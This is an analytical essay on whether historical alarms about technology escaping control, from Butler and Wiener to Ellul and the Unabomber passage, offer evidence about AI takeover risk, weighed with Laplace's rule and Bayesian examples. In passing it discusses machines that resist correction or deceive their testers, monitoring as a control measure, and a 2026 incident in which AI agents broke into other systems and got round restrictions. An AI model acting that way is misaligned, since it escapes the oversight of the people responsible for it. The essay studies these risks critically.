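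It is hard to tell how far Butler was joking. In his letter, people breed, feed and repair machines because people benefit from doing so, and the machines don't plot against anyone. Most of the letter is therefore an early description of system-level autonomy, and machines that can govern themselves appear only in its forecast. Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of what they would become. Winner lists *Erewhon* among the works that use living machines as symbols.

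Alan Turing read *Erewhon* more literally. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he argued that machines could learn from experience, and that once they had begun to think they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He added that they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, people should expect the machines to take control in the way *Erewhon* describes. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he said that even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled.

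Turing is writing about actual machines, not using them as a metaphor for society. But he infers that they would take control from their superior intelligence, without explaining why a machine would seek control or why turning off the power might fail. Later writers tried to fill this gap with instrumental convergence.

In a 1949 piece that Heystee quotes, Wiener warned that once machines can learn, "the genii in the bottle will not willingly go back". In the 1960 article, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he gave two reasons for concern that apply even if a machine isn't hostile. It may act so fast that it finishes before people can step in. It will also pursue the purpose people actually put into it, which may be only an imitation of the one they had in mind.

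One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing a war game. It might win on points while sacrificing everything its owners cared about, including their country's survival. Suppose one plan destroys 90 enemy targets and loses 20 of the country's own cities, while another destroys 60 targets and loses no cities. If the rules award one point per target and ignore cities, the machine chooses the first plan, by 90 points to 60. A general might read those rules without noticing the omission. If the rules also subtract 2 points for each lost city, the first plan scores 90 − 40 = 50, and the machine chooses the second.

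Samuel replied that a machine has no will and merely carries out its programmer's intentions. Wiener's example still holds, because the war machine can do harm without a will of its own. It follows its rules exactly, and the harm comes from the difference between those rules and what the programmer intended.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener also discussed a proposal for a machine that would help to govern a country. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control by itself, but feared that one group of people would use it to control the rest. He went on to describe offices, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that handing decisions to an organisation carries the same risk as handing them to a computer, because neither will give the right answers to the wrong questions. The comparison is sound on that point, but it doesn't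 show that both are equally hard to stop, since soldiers can refuse orders.

### Ellul's case against thinking machines

Ellul published *The Technological System* after Butler, Turing and Wiener had written on the subject. He asks whether the computer will remain an inert instrument or whether "the robot" will "seize its autonomy and replace man", and calls this the most central question about the computer's limits. He answers with some scorn, calling stories about computers that feel affection "stupid" and saying that people who picture the robot as a servant or a rebel don't know what a computer is.

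The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself, and some of Jacques Ellul's contemporaries took this to mean that machines could be alive. Ellul objects that somebody must first supply the instructions. That is true, but it offers little protection. Robert Morris wrote all the instructions for his computer worm and still couldn't stop it after he released it.

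Ellul also argues that computers can't think as people do. Human decisions involve passion, surprise and a willingness to act on incomplete information, whereas a computer only solves problems. People, unlike computers, also know that they are calculating and what the calculation means. These may be good reasons to deny that a computer has a mind, but a machine can pursue a goal without one. A homing torpedo, for example, steers toward a ship without having passions or knowing what a ship is.

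One of his claims does bear on goal pursuit. He says that a computer can never respond in the best way to events its programmer did not foresee. If that were so, people could stop any machine by doing something unexpected. The claim was roughly true of most programs in 1977, but it is not true of AI agents, which look for another route when they find the first one blocked.

Ellul's other judgements about what computers could do have also dated badly. He wrote that chess-playing machines were "still in the realm of fancy", that translation by computer was unintelligible, and that computers had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot". Chess programs had been entering human tournaments since 1967, and one beat the world champion in 1997. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, a famous result about colouring maps.

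In 1977 he expected the speed and power of computers to level off because he thought they were already sufficient. "I was wrong," he wrote in *The Technological Bluff* (1990, first published in French in 1988), where he also admitted that he had given up a book on computers after 200 pages because the subject was always two years ahead of him. His mistaken forecast weakens the earlier argument, since someone who expects computers to stop improving has more reason to treat their present limits as permanent.

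His main reason, though, doesn't depend on what computers can do. Ellul thought it a mistake to look at one computer instead of the whole network, which worked as the nervous system of technological society by passing information between railways, banks, power grids and ministries. No person or committee had ever been able to do this much coordinating, so he saw no rivalry between people and computers.

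He saw a political danger in it. A government could bring together every file on a citizen, from medical operations to bank transactions, in one central computer. He expected privacy laws to fail because the state that enforced them would also control the computer, which in this example does exactly what it is instructed to do.

Winner complained that theorists like Clarke leave out human choice and then conclude that it plays no part. A similar complaint applies to Ellul, who rules out the study of any single machine and so could hardly have discovered that a single machine was dangerous. His rule was useful for his own subject, since nobody can explain a car-dependent city by examining one car. But the rule only limits what he studied, and is not evidence about whether a single machine can be dangerous.

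Ellul also had an explanation for why other people focused on the machine. He thought films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills members of the crew, were decoys. Audiences reject the horrible technology on the screen, feel that they have been vigilant, and then accept the real technology, which is gentle and pleasant. Azaïs, in *End of Technics*, updates this argument by treating artificial general intelligence and the "singularity" (a point beyond which machines improve themselves out of human reach) as myths that hide the technological system.

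Ellul may have been right about the audiences for these stories. But a story can serve another purpose and still describe a real danger. We can find out whether an AI agent will evade correction only by examining the agent.

Ellul's last view of computers strengthened his older thesis. He briefly thought they might help decentralise society if a political revolution happened at the same time, but he expected that chance to last a few years at most. By 1986 he had decided it was gone. A review in Chronicles quotes his verdict in *The Technological Bluff* that "the game is lost", because computers have put the technical system permanently beyond the reach of human will. In his account, they did this without wanting anything themselves.

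### Drifting into dependence

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in 2000. It quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski that separates the two kinds of danger more clearly than Ellul or Winner did. Kaczynski was the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995. Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and said he could easily have been the next target himself, but he thought the argument needed an answer.

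Kaczynski, who admired Ellul, supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. He thinks people would "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He doesn't expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. The machines' decisions would give better results than human ones, so people would leave more and more decisions to them. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

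He also considers what would happen if people kept control. The average person might still control a car or a home computer, but a small elite would run the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. It might kill the rest, persuade them to have fewer children, or keep them contented, like pets.

This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues later called gradual disempowerment. The machines in Kaczynski's first case must be capable enough to make decisions, but they need not resist anyone. Even a perfectly working off switch would not help people who depend on the machines too much to use it. Kaczynski says outright that he is not predicting that machines will seize power, which also shows that the idea was familiar enough by the 1990s that a writer in Ellul's tradition had to set it aside.

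Joy himself most feared machines and organisms that copy themselves. He pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas one robot can become many. Such copying could make a technology impossible to recall even if people didn't depend on it and it had no aims.

### Whether the feared future is already here

Heystee argues that people who worry about an AI getting out of control have missed Ellul's point that technology as a whole is already out of control. Heystee's main example is Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warns that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue some arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and destroy humanity in the process.

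Heystee defines a thing as out of control when it behaves "in a way that is counter to human interests and/or purposes" and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. This definition covers both senses. Bostrom's paperclip machine would clearly meet it, and a technological society can too, if its course is bad for people and they can't change it.

Heystee's own account of technological society may not meet the first half of the definition. He declines to call technique "rogue" because most people take part in it willingly, but if they do, it isn't obviously frustrating their purposes. By the end of the article he makes the weaker claim that technique is "not subordinate to human purposes". Something can fit that description and still serve human purposes, as the tides can for a fishing port.

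Heystee could reply that technique harms people's interests even while it satisfies their wants, as gambling can. The definition allows for that, since it mentions interests as well as purposes, but he would then have to say what those interests are. Ellul, a Christian and an admirer of the anarchists Proudhon and Bakunin, had firm views on this. Heystee says only that society is not organised in pursuit of human ends, "whatever those ends may be".

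Even if he fills this gap and the definition covers both cases, it wouldn't follow that Bostrom's fear has come true. Being unable to change the course of society is different from being outwitted and killed by a machine. Someone who lives below a cracked dam may also have damp walls. Both are problems of water in the house, and a builder can truthfully say that the water is already there. But the owner who warns about the dam hasn't misunderstood anything, and treating the walls won't keep the dam up.

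Heystee more or less accepts this in his closing paragraph. He takes Bostrom's word that a paperclip machine deserves attention, and says he only wants to stop warnings about the future from obscuring the present. That modest conclusion depends only on the claim that people are neglecting a serious problem they already have, so it doesn't require a definition that covers both senses. The bolder statement in his introduction, that the worriers' "basic concerns for the future are already realized in the present", depends on the shared definition, because the two concerns are the same only at that level of generality.

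Heystee accuses Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety of three misunderstandings. One is their assumption that the threat will come from some identifiable machine, although nobody could switch off or reprogram technique. But that assumption is correct for the danger Bostrom describes. Another is their assumption that technology is not yet out of control. Heystee concedes that "no particular machine has yet defiantly resisted us in a significant way", which was fair in 2023. That claim has been less secure since OpenAI agents broke into other systems in 2026, but such incidents are evidence about machines and don't affect his argument about society.

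The remaining charge, and the most important, is that Bostrom and the Center assume people can still direct how AI develops, by pausing it or programming it carefully. Heystee answers that the social forces behind AI "do not listen to such calls and arguments". He also notes that the Center itself expects, in its own report, that the pursuit of efficiency will guide AI development even at the expense of safety, so his opponents partly agree with him on this point. If he is right, Bostrom's advice will be ignored, and the machine that Bostrom fears will become more likely.

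## What the record of past alarms can show about AI

Heystee thinks people who fear losing control of AI have noticed the problem too late, while many sceptics think those people are repeating an old mistake. James A. Lewis, a technology policy specialist, makes the sceptics' case in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. To Lewis, the fear of AI continues "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, but Lewis says we have entered an age of obesity instead. In the early 1970s writers thought the earth couldn't support 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. He adds that people have feared since the Luddites in the early nineteenth century that machines would abolish work, and that each time more jobs appeared than disappeared.

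Others make the same argument. City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* applies it to claims that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and argues that alarmists always imagine they are the first to see the danger. An article from the Genetic Literacy Project, a science-communication group, describes a "Tech Panic Cycle", in which the press loses interest, people adopt the innovation, and the alarmists move on to something newer. One of its examples is Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*, followed eight years later by a calmer piece, "Why the Future Still Needs Us A While Longer".

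The inference has four steps:

1. For generations, people have warned that technology was out of control.
2. The catastrophes they warned of did not happen.
3. People now warn that AI will get out of control.
4. That warning is therefore probably wrong too.

Past false alarms are a reasonable guide to a new alarm of the same kind. Someone whose smoke alarm has gone off twenty times over burnt toast is sensible to check the toaster first the next time. But those false alarms don't help them judge whether a carbon monoxide detector in the next room is right.

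### Where the meaning changes

In the first step, "out of control" mostly describes system-level autonomy, which was Ellul and Winner's concern. In the third step, it describes the machine that people who fear a takeover have in mind, one that pursues a goal and resists correction. The conclusion follows only if the record of alarms about the first is evidence about the second.

Butler, Turing and Wiener warned about machines with purposes of their own, so the record covers more than systems. But the machines that Butler and Turing feared did not exist, so their warnings can't be counted as failed predictions.

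Swoboda and colleagues make a related complaint about people who treat the risks of AI as merely a subclass of the risks of technology in general. They say this ignores "profound differences" between AI and most other technologies. One difference they give is that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent machine. Societies usually learned to manage older technologies from accidents.

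Lewis's own list is broader still. It includes famine, overpopulation and scarce oil, which are not cases of technology out of control in either sense. He also counts as an error a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, because COVID-19 killed 7 million. That figure is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was closer to correct than he allows.

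People sometimes prevent a disaster by acting on a warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Because the catastrophe never came, a careless historian could count the warning as a false alarm.

Lewis makes one exception, nuclear weapons, which he accepts could have destroyed whole societies. There has been no nuclear war between the great powers, but he doesn't conclude that people were wrong to worry. A warning about a risk can be correct even if the disaster never happens, just as faulty wiring is dangerous even in a house that never burns down.

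### Counting alarms

We can use a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to ask how much a clean record would prove. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that before the first trial, every frequency from never to always was equally likely.

Suppose people have raised 20 alarms about technological systems escaping collective control, and no catastrophe followed any of them. The chance of a catastrophe after the next alarm of that kind is then (0 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5%. This estimate depends on what someone believed beforehand. Someone who expected a catastrophe after 1 alarm in 100, as firmly as if they had seen 100 cases, would lower their estimate to 1/120, or about 0.8%. In both cases the record favours the sceptic because it lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe.

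There are no past trials of machines that can plan against people and might overpower them. Applied mechanically, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, but that number comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption. The record therefore leaves the prior (the probability someone gave before looking at the record) unchanged, so a person who began at 1% or 30% stays there. The lack of trials is no reason to begin at 30%. Someone who defends the AI alarm by saying that history can't refute it still needs to support it some other way.

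Many people will be unsure whether AI belongs with the old cases. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and puts the risk at 4.5% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 10, or about 7.3%. The record lowers their estimate a little, but how far depends on how likely they think it is that AI resembles the old cases, which they can't learn from the record.

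That judgement can change the estimated risk by a factor of more than 1,600. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared AI with several groups of past events and obtained probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

No alarm about human extinction could be recorded as having come true, because nobody would be left to record it. Any surviving population will find that it has never gone extinct, whether the risks it faced were large or small. Warnings about system-level autonomy don't have this problem, since people survive the outcome and can report it, as residents of a car-dependent city can.

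People have so far been able to stop today's AI agents when they misbehaved. But a weak agent may behave well only because a takeover would fail, so today's agents provide limited evidence about much stronger ones.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University and the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, don't use the base rate. Other people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths to estimate the risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that history offers qualitative lessons, but they reject numbers derived from it, including reassuring ones.

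*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI is "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, while people and institutions shaped the changes. The paper rejects technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own logic decides what happens to society, and especially "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". That rejection covers two separate claims. History offers a good deal of evidence about determinism in this sense, which is close to what Ellul believed about systems. But the history of electricity has little bearing on whether an AI program could act to shape its own future, which is a question about machines.

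Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this, because they defend the second denial mainly with an argument about how organisations adopt machines. Suppose a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important decisions. They also expect people to keep control without perfect alignment, by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and making it stop safely when something goes wrong.

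The argument works well against a machine that takes orders too literally, since that fault shows up early, but less well against one that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage, because they can look inside the machine and use other AI to check it. The OpenAI incident supports both sides, since the agents got around restrictions that should have contained them, but people eventually stopped them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, disputes that control without alignment is enough.

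It also disputes their classification of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, by which they mean one that may turn out to be exactly zero once researchers know more. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. Research could similarly show that misalignment was never a danger. But when the estimate was 2%, nobody knew the asteroid would miss, and astronomers had good reason to keep measuring.

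In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson, a critic who accepts half of their position. Thompson agreed in 2026 that AI was affecting jobs slowly, much as earlier technologies had. He disagreed about danger, arguing that general-purpose technologies bring new risks that are hard to infer from old patterns, and that AI has abilities that surprise even its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) accepts that someone can hold both views, since their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap.

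### How readily people raise alarms

A sceptic who gives up the base rate can still use the old alarms to show how easily people become alarmed, even if they were about different dangers. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* (2026) reports that every major advance in communications has met dire warnings, beginning with Socrates, who feared that writing would make people forgetful. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* describes short, intense periods of fear for humanity's survival that fade as people get used to whatever had changed. If people raise the alarm over nearly everything, their alarm over AI is weak evidence of danger.

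Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and people raise alarms about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones. That makes 90 true alarms and 540 false ones. The chance that a technology is dangerous, given an alarm, is therefore 90/630, or about 14%, only slightly higher than the 10% chance without that information. The table shows how this probability depends on the rate of false alarms.

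| How often people raise alarms about harmless technologies | Chance of real danger after an alarm, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | About 14% |
| 10% | 50% |

In the first row, people raise alarms equally often whether or not there is danger, so an alarm neither raises nor lowers the probability of danger. Someone who concluded that AI is safer because people worry about it would have to think that people worry more about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones.

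We can't tell from a list of false alarms whether AI is dangerous. Someone would also have to count the harmless technologies that worried nobody, such as the zip fastener, and hardly anyone records the absence of alarm. The kind of alarm matters too. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel might drive passengers mad, but that is very different from predicting that railways would kill everyone. If people rarely predict extinction from harmless machines, such predictions deserve more weight than the general history of panic suggests.

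The rate also depends on who is speaking. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk run too high because people who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because giving a high estimate has become a way to signal membership in the AI safety community. Track records can't easily correct this. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which forecaster was better.

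The number of signatures on a warning can mislead for a similar reason. If five people judge independently, each with the 90% and 60% rates above, five alarms raise a 10% prior to about 46%. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the probability is only 14%, the same as for one alarm. Warnings deserve more weight when the people giving them would lose money or a job by doing so, because they have less reason to raise a false alarm. Lewis thinks the incentives often favor raising alarms, since companies and commentators have found that frightening stories attract attention.

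All of this concerns how far to trust a warning on the word of the people who give it. Someone who can't judge the case for AI risk may have little else to go on, and should discount the warning accordingly. But an argument doesn't become weaker because excitable people repeat it. Before the Large Hadron Collider began work in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the earth. Physicists answered the argument itself rather than citing earlier scares that had come to nothing. They showed that cosmic rays had been striking the earth for billions of years, producing collisions at least as energetic as the collider's, without destroying it. AI has had no comparable natural test, so people have to examine the premises about how training shapes a machine's goals and whether anyone could correct it.

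### How far the record reaches

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path. Evidence against a step is limited in the same way. In the takeover argument, past alarms provide little evidence about whether a capable machine would seek power. They provide more evidence about whether developers would deploy a dangerous machine despite the risk, because that depends on how companies and governments behave under pressure.

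History is somewhat reassuring about competition and safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which competition once made companies less safe, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. In each, this stopped when regulation made companies face the consequences of their own carelessness. Driverless cars are a recent example. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had been lax about safety, and Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

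The record of past alarms offers only limited comfort about AI. Steamboat boilers killed passengers for decades before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852, and a society can learn that slowly only if it survives the accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have done worse with social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product. They also leave out military AI, although a regulator with power over both sides is hardest to find when the rivals are states.

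A record of alarms ought to include the harm done by people acting on them, as the atomic bomb shows. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), by the historian G. Pascal Zachary, calls Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt the mother of all warnings about a new technology. Einstein correctly said that uranium might make a new type of bomb possible. His letter also helped start an American programme to beat Germany to the bomb, though Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

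The record is most relevant to catastrophes caused by system-level drift, such as Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions. The industrial revolution brought crowded cities, harsh work and great inequality, but societies did not collapse permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring comparable harms, which they consider serious but unlikely to be existential. Anyone who predicts that AI will cause a permanent collapse has to explain why societies would not recover.

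Gradual disempowerment comes with such an explanation, since people would lose power because institutions stopped needing them. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines replaced muscle, people turned to work that used their brains, and asks what role would be left once machines took over that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will increasingly specify what AI should do and supervise it, as factory workers came to supervise machines. This may well hold for a long time, but it fails if AI also becomes better and cheaper at supervising.

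The history of horses shows that a long run of successful adaptation can end when its cause disappears. Railways increased the demand for horses in the nineteenth century, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Then engines became good enough to do that work as well, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The comparison with people is far from exact, because people can vote, own property and see what is coming. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a transformation may be gradual and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

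### Whether the old alarms were false

A defender of Ellul would reject the second step of the inference. Ellul predicted that people would lose the ability to direct technical change and come to accept its standards, not that machines would kill everyone. People in such a society would naturally report that nothing had gone wrong. The defender therefore thinks they have grown used to their loss of control, rather than recovered from a panic as the sceptic believes.

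*The doomers were right* (2025), by the blogger algon33, gives a popular version of this reply. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. algon33 answers that many of the famous alarmists were right, and that television and the internet, for example, did damage people's ability to read difficult books. Even if that is so, harm isn't the same as loss of control. Socrates may have been right that writing weakens the memory, but people who knew that might still choose to write. A defender of Ellul must show that people wanted to change course and couldn't, or that technique had changed what they were able to want.

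In an essay that Zachary quotes, Winner describes a milder form of the problem. He says that most people outside universities think they must scramble to keep up with technical developments whose course is effectively beyond "deliberation and judgement". Such a widespread belief can help make itself true, because people who think a change is inevitable have no reason to oppose it. But it can also be mistaken. An article in Fast Company Middle East notes that smartphones had come to seem a fact of life before American school districts began banning them from classrooms. These bans exert only limited control and leave most of the dependence on phones in place, but Ellul's thesis leaves little room for even that much control.

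If every adaptation counts as further proof of captivity, no evidence could show that an alarm was false, and the record can't help either Ellul's defender or the sceptic. Choosing cases by their outcome also limits what the record can show. *Precedents for the unprecedented* (2026) catalogues past harms to show that fears about superintelligence follow familiar patterns of failure. Such a catalogue can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it leads to disaster, because the cases that ended well are missing.

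Suppose, though, that the defender applied fair tests and found that 5 of the 20 old alarms had come true. Laplace's rule would then give the next alarm of that kind a 6/22 chance, or about 27%, of coming true. That would be bad news about AI because it would raise our estimate of the chance that people will deploy a dangerous machine even when many of them object, though it would not be evidence about whether the machine would be dangerous.
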